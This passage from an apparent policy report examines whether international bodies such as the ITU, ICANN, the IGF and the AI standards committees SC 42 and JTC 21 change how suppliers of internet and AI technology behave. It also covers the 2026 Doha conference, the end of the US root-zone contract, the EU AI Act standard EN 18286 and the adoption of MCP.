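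African states also won a vote, 77 to 33, to add a line to the preamble recognising every member state's right of access to international telecommunication services. The proposal responded to complaints about sanctions that had cut some countries off from foreign services. Dependent states were in effect asking suppliers to give up a chokepoint.

Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did, including China, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, South Korea and Nigeria. The United States refused, as did Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia, most EU members, India and Kenya. American officials said that the treaty should not extend to the internet. Some of the countries that refused were worried about censorship, so the split was not simply between suppliers and customers. But the countries that hosted the main internet companies did not join the new treaty, and their networks kept operating as before.

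That dispute has continued. In 2025 the United States asked an ITU group reviewing the treaty to record a "continued lack of consensus" in its final report. Two days before the Doha conference opened in November 2026, African countries proposed changes to how the review works, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. American negotiators have also tried to keep the ITU out of other parts of internet governance, such as the domain name system, which the non-profit ICANN coordinates. In 2022 they prevented more ambitious changes to the ITU's resolution on internet-based networks, according to USCIB, an American business association.

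China has had its own failure at the ITU. In September 2019 Huawei, with Chinese telephone companies and a government ministry, proposed "New IP", a redesign of the internet's basic protocols for uses such as remote surgery and holograms. Under the proposal, the ITU would design the new network from the top down. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the engineers' body that maintains TCP/IP, replied that existing protocols could evolve to meet those needs. European governments and the United States also objected, partly because they feared the design would make state control easier, and the ITU's study groups had stopped work on the proposal by the end of 2020. Huawei was a leading maker of network equipment, but almost nobody was using New IP, and the ITU could not get people to use it.

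### The ITU's mandate and standards for AI

At the ITU's conference in Bucharest, governments adopted Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), which ties the ITU's role in AI closely to telecommunications. Members asked the ITU to study how AI could make networks more efficient, encourage networks that can support AI services, and share information with developing countries. The resolution puts no duty on AI developers. CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution* traces the text to a joint American and Canadian proposal and a European one, so the United States, the main supplier state, helped set these limits.

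The ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) counts more than 470 AI standards and related publications, some still in development. Their subjects include image compression, robots, the environmental impact of AI systems and AI tools for running 5G networks. Hardly any concern how companies train or release frontier models.

The total also does not show who wrote the standards or who uses them. Members that can spare engineers for the meetings write the drafts, and Chinese firms have been active. In 2019, ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among those proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. Developing countries often adopt ITU standards because they lack the staff to write their own, so a seller's draft can end up in its customers' purchasing rules.

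The ITU's work on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, looks a little like OSI. One study group is writing standards on security and identity for agents, and in July 2026 the ITU announced a new Focus Group on Agentic AI. But Anthropic published a protocol for connecting models to outside tools in 2024, Google published one that lets agents communicate with each other in 2025, and developers already use both. An ITU standard might fill a gap in these protocols, for instance on proving who is responsible for an agent, but it is unlikely to replace them.

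The ITU reaches the most people in dependent states through training. In 2025 Egypt led the adoption of a resolution that calls on the Development Sector to give technical assistance on AI, mainly to developing countries, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*. A Japanese-funded project trained 253 people from 16 states that year. The ITU also plans to work with Google's charitable arm and another foundation on teacher training and AI school clubs in Ghana, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire.

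Whose tools the pupils learn partly determines whether such a programme deepens dependence. The ITU also coordinates GENIE.AI, an open generative AI system that governments can adapt, and runs a "sandbox" that offers researchers shared computing power, data and models. If these projects grow, they could make it easier to do without a foreign supplier. The ITU's secretariat has asked for extra money for its AI work, and the Council used some of the 2025 savings to pay for short-term staff.

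### Presidents and chief executives

Since 2017, the ITU has run AI for Good, a platform for showing uses of AI that might help with development. Its summit has become one of the largest meetings on AI. The 2026 summit and a parallel forum drew more than 12,000 people from 177 countries, according to the ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). The AI for Good Global Commission first met the same week. Its co-chairs are Paul Kagame, Rwanda's president, and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the American cloud software company Salesforce. Its vice-chair is Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the ITU's secretary-general.

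The commission could help small countries get better terms, since their presidents rarely have regular access to the heads of large technology companies. But the commissioners' call for urgent action on trust and fair access did not oblige any company to do anything, and companies that sell AI already have a commercial reason to meet heads of government. Until a company offers something through the commission that it would not have offered to a promising customer, the commission looks more like ratification of technical dependence than coordination.

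In November 2026, the ITU and Türkiye's presidency of the COP31 climate talks launched a more demanding commitment, the Antalya AI Pledge. Companies and governments that sign it promise measurable steps to limit AI's climate footprint (ITU, 2026). The pledge is voluntary, so in von Stein's terms it may screen the firms that sign rather than constrain them.

### What Doha decided on AI

The Plenipotentiary Conference, which met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026, considered six proposals to change Resolution 214. Five, which CircleID called modest, came from African, European and Arab groupings, from Australia, and from China, India and Vietnam together. In the sixth, the United States proposed replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", deleting references to shared concerns and barring the ITU from supporting work on AI governance, regulation and ethics.

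CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026) reported that President Trump had announced the new name in September and rejected international control of AI as a "globalist scheme". The 2022 resolution does not mention ethics or regulation, but the ITU's activities had gone beyond the text. Its staff teach a course in which officials draft five-year plans for governing AI, and they help to organise the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A ban would probably have covered both activities.

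The United States' attempt to restrict one such body is some evidence against the realist view that they do not matter, but it is weak evidence because filing a proposal takes little effort. The United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) had also asked for no change to the ITU's founding treaties. It argued that members could alter general policy more effectively through "more dynamic mechanisms".

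Of the 179 states that attended, 158 signed the Final Acts (CircleID, *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*). Governments agreed to expand the ITU's work on AI (Arete News, *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications*, 2026). The agreed priorities are secure and interoperable use of AI, support for international AI standards and best practices that make networks more efficient and resilient, and help for developing countries to build skills (Gibson, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, 2026).

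The main new priority is standards, which the 2022 resolution had mentioned only as other organisations' work. Governance, regulation and ethics are not among the priorities. The United States may have succeeded in keeping them out, or members may have kept to the old limits. Either way, the conference gave the ITU more work, and none of the announced priorities calls for a frontier developer or a supplier state to change its conduct. The public cannot yet check the wording, because the ITU has restricted the provisional Final Acts to authorised users.

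### The five questions

Put to the ITU, the test gives nearly opposite answers for its oldest work and its newest.

| | Radio spectrum and satellite orbits | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Operators alter beams, power and frequencies, and unused claims lapse | No clear case of a frontier developer changing course |
| Cost | Redesigned systems, launch deadlines and lost claims | Staff time, sponsorship and training budgets |
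| Reach | Binds supplier states too, with weak enforcement | Mostly ministries, regulators and trainees; standards are voluntary |
| Access | Every member can file and object; using an orbit takes money or a partner | Training and some shared computing, but no right to chips or frontier models |
| Durability | Leaving would put an operator's protection abroad at risk | Training could continue without Washington, but supply would stay in the same hands |

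In January 2026, the United States announced that it would leave dozens of international organisations, but not the ITU. It has stayed because American satellite companies need other countries to respect their frequencies, and because officials want to compete with China over technical standards. The first motive supports the view that the ITU creates coordination. The second doesn't help settle the question, because it would be just as strong if the standards only recorded what each side was already selling.

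The difference between the two columns comes mostly from the technology. A satellite operator that ignores its neighbours can lose its own signal, so it gains little from going alone in the standards game. A model running in Virginia does not stop another from running in Nairobi, so its developer loses almost nothing by ignoring the ITU.

AI agents are beginning to cause something closer to radio interference. Arete News reported that the UN's trade agency called for mandatory reporting after OpenAI notified it of activity that had targeted the agency's system more than 16,000 times. But radio interference runs in both directions, and the agency has no comparable way to disrupt OpenAI. Spectrum rules grew out of mutual harm, so a supplier that causes harm without facing it in return has much less reason to accept limits on its conduct.

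## Did the internet governance forums change who controlled the internet?

The United States had a particular reason to keep the ITU away from the domain name system. Until 2016, a US government contract covered the system's most sensitive part, and no other government had a comparable arrangement.

The domain name system turns a name such as example.ke into the number that computers use to find one another. Its top level, the root zone, lists every top-level domain, such as .com or Kenya's .ke, and the machines that hold the records for each one. If the entry for .ke disappeared, websites and email addresses ending in .ke would stop working for most of the world within days, as stored copies of the entry expired.

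In 1998 the US government backed the creation of the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, to make policy for this system. But it kept a check on the root zone. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, signed a contract with ICANN in 2000 and renewed it several times. If Kenya wanted to change its entry, the request took this route:

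1. Kenya's registry asked ICANN for the change, and ICANN reviewed the request.
2. NTIA checked that ICANN had followed the agreed procedures and authorised the change.
3. Verisign, the American company that also runs .com, edited the list and sent it to the operators of the root servers, the machines that publish it.

In *Testimony of Assistant Secretary Strickling on Protecting Internet Freedom*, Strickling (2016), the head of NTIA, told a Senate subcommittee that the US government's role under its contract with ICANN was "limited and clerical". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*, however, the contract arguably gave Washington more influence over ICANN than other governments had. Mueller (2015), a Georgia Tech professor who took part in many of the arguments over ICANN, described the functions covered by the contract as one of the internet's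 few centralised points of control.

These descriptions are compatible, since a clerical approval matters little until someone orders it withheld. Washington is not known to have used the step to cut off a country, and Farrell and Newman found that it had no legal means to make internet companies cut one off. But other governments had to plan for the possibility. Tech Policy Press' *Internet Protocols, Power and the Rebirth of the Border* links some national laws on data storage and routing to that worry.

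### What governments settled for in Tunis

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit that the ITU had proposed, met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. Many governments objected to the United States alone supervising a resource that they all used. The United States had declared in June 2005 that it would keep its role in authorising changes to the root zone, and it kept that role. Das Gupta (2005), in *Net WSIS outcome*, reported that American negotiators secured the deal on 15 November, the day before the Tunis summit opened. The deal gave the other governments a new forum that could not make binding decisions.

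In WSIS's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), governments agreed that all of them "should have an equal role and responsibility" for international internet governance. They also agreed that existing arrangements had "worked effectively" and that governments should stay out of day-to-day technical matters that did not affect public policy. If NTIA's check of root zone changes was merely clerical, as the US government maintained, it was one of those technical matters, and the promise of an equal role did not apply to it. A separate process of "enhanced cooperation" was meant to put governments on an equal footing, but two later working groups could not agree on how to do this.

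The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) first met in Athens in 2006. Its mandate lets participants discuss policy, share expertise, identify emerging problems and, where appropriate, make recommendations. But the IGF has no oversight function, cannot replace existing bodies and has no part in running the internet.

In the short term, the Tunis deal did little more than ratify dependence, because governments approved an existing arrangement and the United States carried on as before. The exception was a clause in which governments agreed that no country should be involved in decisions about another country's national domain. This addressed the harm that small states had most reason to fear. But Washington had already acknowledged in June that governments had a legitimate interest in their own domains, and nobody could enforce the clause.

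### The dispute over multistakeholder governance

In multistakeholder governance, companies, civil society groups and engineers take part in their own right alongside governments. Supporters use the term for both ICANN and the IGF, although only ICANN makes decisions.

In *Power Plays in Global Internet Governance*, Carr (2015) argued that the multistakeholder model mostly reinforces existing power. Limiting the role of governments, though apparently neutral, mainly restrained those that wanted to change the system, because American preferences were already part of how it worked. The leading companies were also American, and their interests largely matched Washington's. When a business association proposed five representatives for a committee ahead of a 2014 conference in Brazil, all five were Americans working for US companies.

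Carr found that civil society groups had the least power. A classification of 44 internet governance tasks did not list them as the main actor for any task. Of 60 organisations at a planning meeting for the same conference, more than two-thirds came from the West or Brazil. Carr argues that civil society's presence makes the process look consultative without giving the other participants much trouble. Carr draws on the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's idea that dominant groups rule partly by winning consent. Supporters presented the model as the one that protected freedom online, which made its opponents look like opponents of freedom.

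The evidence on attendance is persuasive, but it doesn't show what a more representative group would have decided. Carr's defenders and opponents agree on more than the tone of the debate suggests. Laura DeNardis, a scholar of internet governance, credits the multistakeholder model's decentralised structure for much of the internet's resilience, but *Multistakeholderism* (Raymond and DeNardis, 2015) found that internet governance often fails to live up to its multistakeholder rhetoric. Defenders of the model argue that spreading tasks across many bodies makes the system hard for anyone to capture, even if the people in those bodies are unequal.

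Mueller's defence is narrower, covering ICANN but not the IGF. The Internet Governance Project's *New Book Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025), which summarises Mueller's book, credits ICANN's private-sector model with insulating the internet's registries from struggles between states. In an interview with Hendrix, *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future* (2025), Mueller doubted that a UN forum without "any regulatory leverage on anything" was the right place for these discussions. Mueller also conceded that participation takes money and time, which favours specialists and businesses.

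Supporters of the IGF value it for other reasons. Afnic, which runs France's .fr domain, points to the informal understanding that develops in a forum where no participant can claim pre-eminence. IGF participants also run working groups between the yearly meetings, and people in most UN member states have set up their own versions, including more than 170 national, regional and youth forums. An official from a small country can meet engineers at these forums and raise a problem before any treaty body takes it up. These contacts probably influence some national policies, but the number of forums does not measure that influence.

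The CircleID blog post *Multistakerholderism and Its Discontents* goes further and credits the model with helping to save the internet from a potentially existential crisis two decades ago. It assumes that governments would otherwise have taken control through an intergovernmental body. That may be right, but it also supports Carr, because if the IGF absorbed the pressure for such a body, it protected the American contract for another decade.

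### Why the United States gave up the contract

On 14 March 2014, NTIA announced that it would give up its role if ICANN's community could agree on a plan that kept the system secure and open. NTIA ruled out in advance any replacement led by governments or an intergovernmental organisation. Over the next two years, according to Strickling, participants held more than 600 meetings and calls and exchanged more than 33,000 messages.

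The contract expired on 1 October 2016, after a federal court in Texas refused to intervene. On 20 October, NTIA stopped requiring Verisign to get its authorisation for changes, according to the agency's *Quarterly Report on the Transition of the Stewardship* (2016).

| | Before October 2016 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the root zone | ICANN reviews, NTIA authorises, Verisign publishes | ICANN reviews, Verisign publishes |
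| Terms for managing names, numbers and protocol lists | Contract between NTIA and ICANN | Direct agreements between ICANN and the bodies that rely on the lists |
| Outside control over ICANN's board | NTIA could not reject a budget or remove a director | Groups in ICANN's community can do both |
| Role of governments in ICANN | Advisory | Still advisory; the board needs 60% rather than 50% to reject advice to which no government objects |
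| ICANN's legal home | California | California |
| The .com domain | The Commerce Department oversees some terms, including price caps | The same |

The transition brought no one new into the process and made other governments more equal to the United States only by ending its special role.

Both organisations that handle the root zone, ICANN and Verisign, are still subject to American law. When Verisign's contract with ICANN to maintain the root zone ran out in 2024, the two renewed it for eight years (Murphy 2024, *Verisign gets eight more years running the root*). The Commerce Department renewed its own agreement on .com the same year. Consumers have brought an antitrust case over .com in a California federal court (Law360, *Verisign, ICANN Accused Of Locking In .Com Monopoly*). A future US government that wanted to interfere with the root zone could try a court order, sanctions or a new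 law. These would be slower and more public than withholding a signature, so the transition reduced the government's power over the root zone but did not end it.

ICANN also changed. Mueller told Hendrix that its board had sidelined critics who won seats in an early election, and that ICANN later abolished such elections. Its community then had little power over it, which was one reason the United States had kept the contract. NTIA made the transition depend on reform, and ICANN accepted rules that let its community dismiss the whole board. This is coordination in the full sense, since each side gave up control it had held for years.

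Mueller begins his explanation of the timing with the ITU's conference in Dubai in December 2012, where other governments attacked Washington for praising private governance while holding special power over ICANN. In June 2013, Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance made that power harder to defend. The surveillance did not run through ICANN, but Mueller thought it not entirely unfair that people linked the two politically. In October, the heads of ICANN and the main engineering bodies met in Montevideo, criticised the surveillance and called for faster internationalisation of ICANN's functions. Those bodies had been Washington's natural allies, so their statement also weakens Carr's account of closely aligned interests.

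Brazil's president then called NETmundial, the 2014 conference where participants discussed how to carry out the transition. It met in April, a month after NTIA's announcement, so the meeting itself cannot have caused the decision, though the plan to hold it may have.

Strickling explained the decision mainly by American interests. Governments could cite the contract when they demanded that the UN or the ITU take over, and ending it would deprive them of that argument. Strickling reported that almost 30 of the 89 states that had sided against the United States in Dubai later joined the governments' consensus to move the transition plan forward. Ted Cruz, who led the opposition to the transition, chaired the hearing, so Strickling had good reason to stress what the United States gained and play down what it gave up. His account still fits the condition NTIA set in advance, which excluded the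 outcome Washington most feared.

American interests explain the terms of the transition better than the forum does, and the surveillance disclosures probably explain its timing. The IGF's mandate covered critical internet resources, so its meetings gave critics a regular place to complain. But seven years of complaints there had not persuaded the US government, which acted once the contract threatened something it valued more than the contract itself. In terms of the standards game, the events of 2012 and 2013 made going alone less attractive. The United States had also said since 1998 that its role was temporary, so it might eventually have given up that role without this pressure.

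### A permanent forum

The UN extended the IGF's temporary mandate in 2010 and 2015, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*. In December 2025, governments completed WSIS+20, a 20-year review of the summit. They made the IGF a permanent UN forum in resolution 80/173, the General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). The IGF's secretariat stays in the UN's economic and social department.

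They also asked the forum to work on setting up a dialogue among governments, with other participants present, and to report its outcomes to other UN bodies, but gave it no power to make binding decisions. They promised "appropriate staffing and resources" under the UN's normal budget procedures, but left the means to a later funding proposal from the secretary-general. Because the IGF had long depended on voluntary contributions, this proposal matters more to its work than its permanent status does.

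The resolution can be read in opposing ways. In it, governments reaffirmed that internet governance must remain "global and multi-stakeholder in nature", but RCC, a telecommunications grouping of post-Soviet states, presents it as support for consolidating a multilateral approach, in which governments lead. Governments also recognised that fair inclusion in the digital economy requires action against concentrations of technological capacity and market power, but they did not require any company to reduce them.

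### The five questions

| | Internet Governance Forum | End of the US contract |
|---|---|---|
| Change | No clear case of a government or company giving up control because of it | NTIA stopped authorising changes; ICANN accepted outside power over its board |
| Cost | Travel, staff time and donations | Washington lost a reserve power and fought opponents in Congress; ICANN's board lost autonomy |
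| Reach | Nobody accepts duties | The United States and ICANN, which both controlled the resource, accepted the change |
| Access | Anyone can take part, but gains no right over the root zone | Community groups can enforce their powers; governments can only advise |
| Durability | Meetings could continue without Washington if the money lasts | The new arrangement has worked without NTIA since 2016, but under American law |

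Domain Brief's *Das IAB stellt sich gegen das geplante Aufsichtsmodell für die Root-Server* reported that the Internet Architecture Board, a committee of senior engineers, objected in October 2026 to a plan for a council to oversee the root servers. The 12 organisations that run the servers would hold half of the council's 24 votes, and the engineers want seats for other groups, including governments. ICANN's board is considering the plan, and no US official has to approve the result. For a country that relies on the root zone, this is better than the old contract, though its government still has no vote.

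A discussion forum for AI, such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is open and has no binding power, like the IGF. Its attendance is probably also uneven, as at the IGF, since a frontier developer can send specialists to Geneva more easily than a small ministry can. Such a forum can put a complaint on the agenda, introduce people who later work together and help officials learn what other countries have tried, but it does not give a dependent state a right to chips or models.

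The conditions that helped to end the root zone contract are mostly missing from AI. Washington had one power to give up, and American companies lost no sales when it did. Export licences for chips serve a security policy that the United States values, and frontier models earn their developers a great deal of money. Internet users benefit from sharing one root zone, so Washington took the threat of splitting it or moving it to the UN seriously, whereas AI customers can use different models without breaking a common network.

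The United States had also promised in 1998 to withdraw from the domain name system, so its critics could hold it to that promise for the next 16 years. An AI forum would be more useful to dependent states if a supplier had made a similarly specific promise, because delegates could ask every year whether the supplier had kept it.

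## Whose technology do AI standards bodies write into their rules?

A technical standard sets out what a product, or the organisation that makes it, has to do, usually in enough detail for an outsider to check. This makes it more specific than most promises that delegates could hold a supplier to. Apart from the ITU, two committees write most of the formal standards for AI. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), writes international standards. JTC 21 writes European standards under CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies.

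### How a draft becomes a standard

Countries join SC 42 through their national standards bodies. In December 2020 ISO listed 31 participating members, which have a duty to vote, and 16 observers, so about one country in four was involved. A standard normally goes through these stages:

1. A national body proposes it. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must agree, and at least five must supply experts.
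2. A working group of those experts writes the draft. They sit as individuals rather than as delegates. An editor looks after the text, and a chair called a convenor judges when the group has reached consensus.
3. National bodies comment on the draft, and the working group revises it.
4. All national bodies can vote, with one vote each. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
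5. ISO and IEC publish the standard, after another vote if the text has changed in substance.

JTC 21 works in much the same way, but larger countries' votes count for more. *Status and Future Prospects of the Standardization Framework Industry 4.0* (2025) explains that CEN's members must also adopt a European standard unchanged and withdraw any conflicting national standard. By contrast, a country is free to ignore an SC 42 standard. Groups that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment have a legal right to take part in the European work, but they cannot vote.

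Votes probably matter less than these rules suggest. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed American and European companies about their influence on ISO and IEC product standards. The Europeans reported more success, despite the United States' huge market and many good engineers. Büthe and Mattli traced the difference to what happens before a vote. A European country usually has one main standards body, which hears about a proposal early, collects its companies' views and sends experts who argue for the same thing. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, so its companies often heard about a proposal after the working group had made the main choices. The pattern was reversed in accounting rules, where the United States had the single strong national body and American companies had the advantage.

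A company's own report of its influence is a weak measure, and the survey is old. It also treated each company as a member of one national system, but a multinational can join the standards body of each European country where it has a branch. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations to JTC 21, including Ireland's, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. This gives Microsoft early information from several countries at once, which Büthe and Mattli found American firms lacked. It does not give the company three votes, because a head of delegation has to defend the position agreed at home.

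### Counting the people in the room

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names of JTC 21's experts, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched for them on LinkedIn. It identified 143, including some named in other users' posts or on conference pages. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

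Nearly a quarter of the company employees, about 13 people, worked for American corporations. Civil society had the same number, so American firms did not dominate by headcount, but their presence was more concentrated. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each, as did China's Huawei, while most European companies had one. Headcount is also a poor measure of who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee told the Observatory that about 20 people follow the drafts and at most five write them. A large company can pay an employee to do that writing.

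The LinkedIn sample is incomplete, since the European Commission puts the number of experts at more than 200. Consultants also have more reason than civil servants to advertise their committee work, which could inflate their share. JTC 21 surveyed its experts in March 2025 and got the opposite result. Civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half, the Commission told the EU's ombudsman in February 2026. Labels may explain part of the gap, because a consultant with corporate clients could truthfully tick "independent". The Commission has no official breakdown, and the committee's online platform records only which national body appointed each expert.

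The Commission also defended a large role for industry, arguing that companies are the main users of these standards and have the necessary technical knowledge. That is a fair reason to include companies, but it doesn't explain why the public cannot know who the experts work for. The ombudsman closed the inquiry in November 2026 without finding maladministration, but made suggestions for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026).

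There is even less evidence on SC 42. Corporate Europe Observatory found no count of ISO participants more recent than a 2004 study, in which industry and consultants made up half and non-governmental organisations 3%. The American National Standards Institute runs SC 42's secretariat. The chair, Wael Diab, came from the United States but, according to the Observatory, was a vice-president in Huawei's research arm, so he would count as American by country and Chinese by employer. Employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led working groups. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses participating membership of SC 42 as one measure of a country's work on AI standards, but a country can be a participating member without drafting any standards.

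### Two ways a voluntary standard gains force

ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 completed in 2023, describes a management system for AI. An organisation that follows it has to assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records and review its performance. The organisation can then pay an independent auditor to check this and issue a certificate, which normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. Amazon's cloud business announced its certification in November 2024, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025.

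The certificate has force only if customers ask for it, for instance when a hospital makes it a condition of a tender. It covers the organisation's procedures, not any particular model. Large cloud companies already held similar certificates for information security, so they probably had to change little. Von Stein's question about treaties applies here too, since the companies that sought a certificate early may already have worked this way.

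European law gives standards more force. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that sell "high-risk" systems, such as tools for hiring or policing, must meet requirements on risk management, data, human oversight and other matters. The Act states these requirements in general terms, and the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to work out the details in harmonised standards, meaning standards written at its request. If the Commission approves a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", meaning the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that its method is good enough, so most will prefer the standard.

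JTC 21 can also adopt texts from SC 42 directly, and CEN and CENELEC's agreements with ISO and IEC favour this. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that, by the end of 2023, ISO had written 35% of CEN's standards and IEC 81% of CENELEC's. This saves work and makes trade easier. It also means that an American or Chinese engineer editing an international standard could be drafting a text that later has legal effect in the 27 EU countries.

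### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

JTC 21 nearly adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as its standard for the quality management that Article 17 of the AI Act requires. According to an expert who sat on both JTC 21 and SC 42, American participants and the largest technology companies pressed hard for this. A Microsoft employee who had edited ISO/IEC 42001 at SC 42 was also JTC 21's editor for quality management.

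The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act, partly because of what the standard means by "risk". ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risk to the organisation's own objectives, so managers whose hiring tool wrongly rejects disabled applicants could weigh that harm against the profit from the tool. The Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, which a company may not trade against its profit in the same way. The standard also covers an organisation, while the Act regulates products.

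JTC 21's experts therefore went through the text line by line, keeping what fitted and replacing the rest. The argument delayed their work by more than a year. Some people suspected that the large companies had wanted the delay, but nobody has shown this.

This episode is good evidence of coordination because the earlier plan is on record. Europe adopted a different text from the one large suppliers wanted. Experts and civil society groups on the committee raised the objections, but the Commission's power to withhold the presumption of conformity probably decided the outcome. Without a large market and a law behind it, JTC 21 might well have adopted the international standard, as European committees often do.

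The result was EN 18286, the first standard written to support the AI Act. In October 2025, with the work badly late, CEN and CENELEC had allowed JTC 21 to publish some standards without a final vote if the public enquiry went well. Comments from that enquiry would wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). EN 18286 still went to a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026 (iTeh Standards, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal, and it has given a presumption of conformity with Article 17 since 14 October (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026).

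The rest of the set is unfinished. JTC 21's drafts on risk management and on logging, the automatic recording of what a system does, went out for comment only in May 2026. The EU has also postponed the duties themselves, by 16 months according to Tanner and colleagues, so most high-risk systems now have until December 2027. Companies can already use EN 18286, but few of them have any duties to meet yet.

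Karen Yeung and a co-author, Shaw, argue that when a standard raises serious political disagreement, the Commission should lead the work and issue "common specifications" itself, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The AI Act gives the Commission this power. In February 2026 it had no plans to use it but said it would reconsider if the finished standards fell short. The power may help even if the Commission never uses it, because companies that want a say in the text have a reason to make the committee's version acceptable.

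EN 18286 also has a limited reach. It applies to high-risk systems, while a separate code of practice covers general-purpose models. OpenAI or Google would need the standard only when selling something like a hiring tool. A small firm in Lisbon that builds a hiring tool on an American model would need it, or some equivalent, from its first sale. Much of the paperwork may therefore fall on firms that build on these models, which would have to ask the model's developer for any information they lack.

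### A protocol that spread without a committee

Companies have settled some technical questions among themselves much faster. Before there was a shared protocol, developers had to write a separate connector for each AI application and each tool it used, such as a calendar or a database. Connecting 10 applications to 100 tools could take 1,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool implements it once, for a total of 110 implementations.

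Anthropic published such a protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024 and let anyone use it for free. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025. Google announced its support a few weeks later, and Microsoft added MCP to several of its products that spring. All of them compete with Anthropic, but a separate protocol would have left their users with fewer tools. Anthropic had moved first in a situation very close to the simplest version of the standards game, where agreeing on any standard is better for everyone than agreeing on none.

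In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation belongs to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. At that point Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers (programs that offer a tool through MCP) and over 97 million monthly downloads of the main developer kits. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same software repeatedly. Even so, Anthropic's main competitors were using MCP before any neutral body owned it.

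The foundation therefore did not cause MCP's rise, and later growth is hard to credit to it because use was already climbing steeply. The main change was that rivals no longer had to worry that Anthropic might alter the licence or shut them out of decisions. MCP's existing maintainers kept control of technical matters. By July 2026 MCP was one of two protocols that AI companies were working to standardise together, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). The foundation's real contribution may be keeping competitors on one version, though the only sign of that would be the absence of a split.

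MCP came from an American company, but it can make governments less dependent on that company's models. If Kenya's land registry offered its records through MCP, the government could switch from one company's model to another's, or to an open-weight model in its own data centre, without rebuilding the connection. MCP does not reduce dependence on suppliers of chips or cloud services. Governments have no formal role in it, and the foundation's leading founding members were all American companies, but governments do not need permission to use it.

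Formal committees are at a disadvantage in setting protocols, as OSI's failure against TCP/IP showed. By the time SC 42 could propose a protocol, appoint experts, collect comments and vote, developers would have built thousands of tools on something else. The committees have done more where no company gains by moving first, such as in deciding what a quality system must contain. So the technology everyone ends up using tends to come from suppliers, and the formal bodies mostly write rules for managing it.

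### What the AI companies offered the G7

On 17 June 2026, the heads of leading AI companies had lunch with the G7 leaders in Évian, France. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted cooperation that excluded China and covered trade in chips and structured access to frontier models, meaning access under agreed conditions. This account comes from PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), which cites an unnamed source quoted by CNBC.

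OpenAI's head of global affairs said that leaders from outside the United States had accepted that Washington could take the lead on standards. But The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reported that the lunch produced no binding commitments. The companies would benefit from one set of rules instead of many, so their support for common standards does not show that they would accept costly ones.

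Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the FCC, made the main objection in the Brookings article, writing that "voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard." He wanted the G7 to accept the offer only if governments and civil society took part and the resulting rules were enforceable. He also wanted the rules to cover how companies treat competitors and customers, including access to computing power. He thought technical standards alone would solve the companies' problem and let governments appear to be acting.

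Wheeler gave two models. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, writes rules against money laundering and publicly lists countries that fail to meet them. The Basel Committee writes capital rules for banks, which national regulators enforce. An earlier Brookings study (2024) warned that government engagement can damage the bottom-up, research-driven character of standards work. That concern has some weight for protocols like MCP, but much less for rules on market conduct, because companies have little reason to write rules that restrict themselves.

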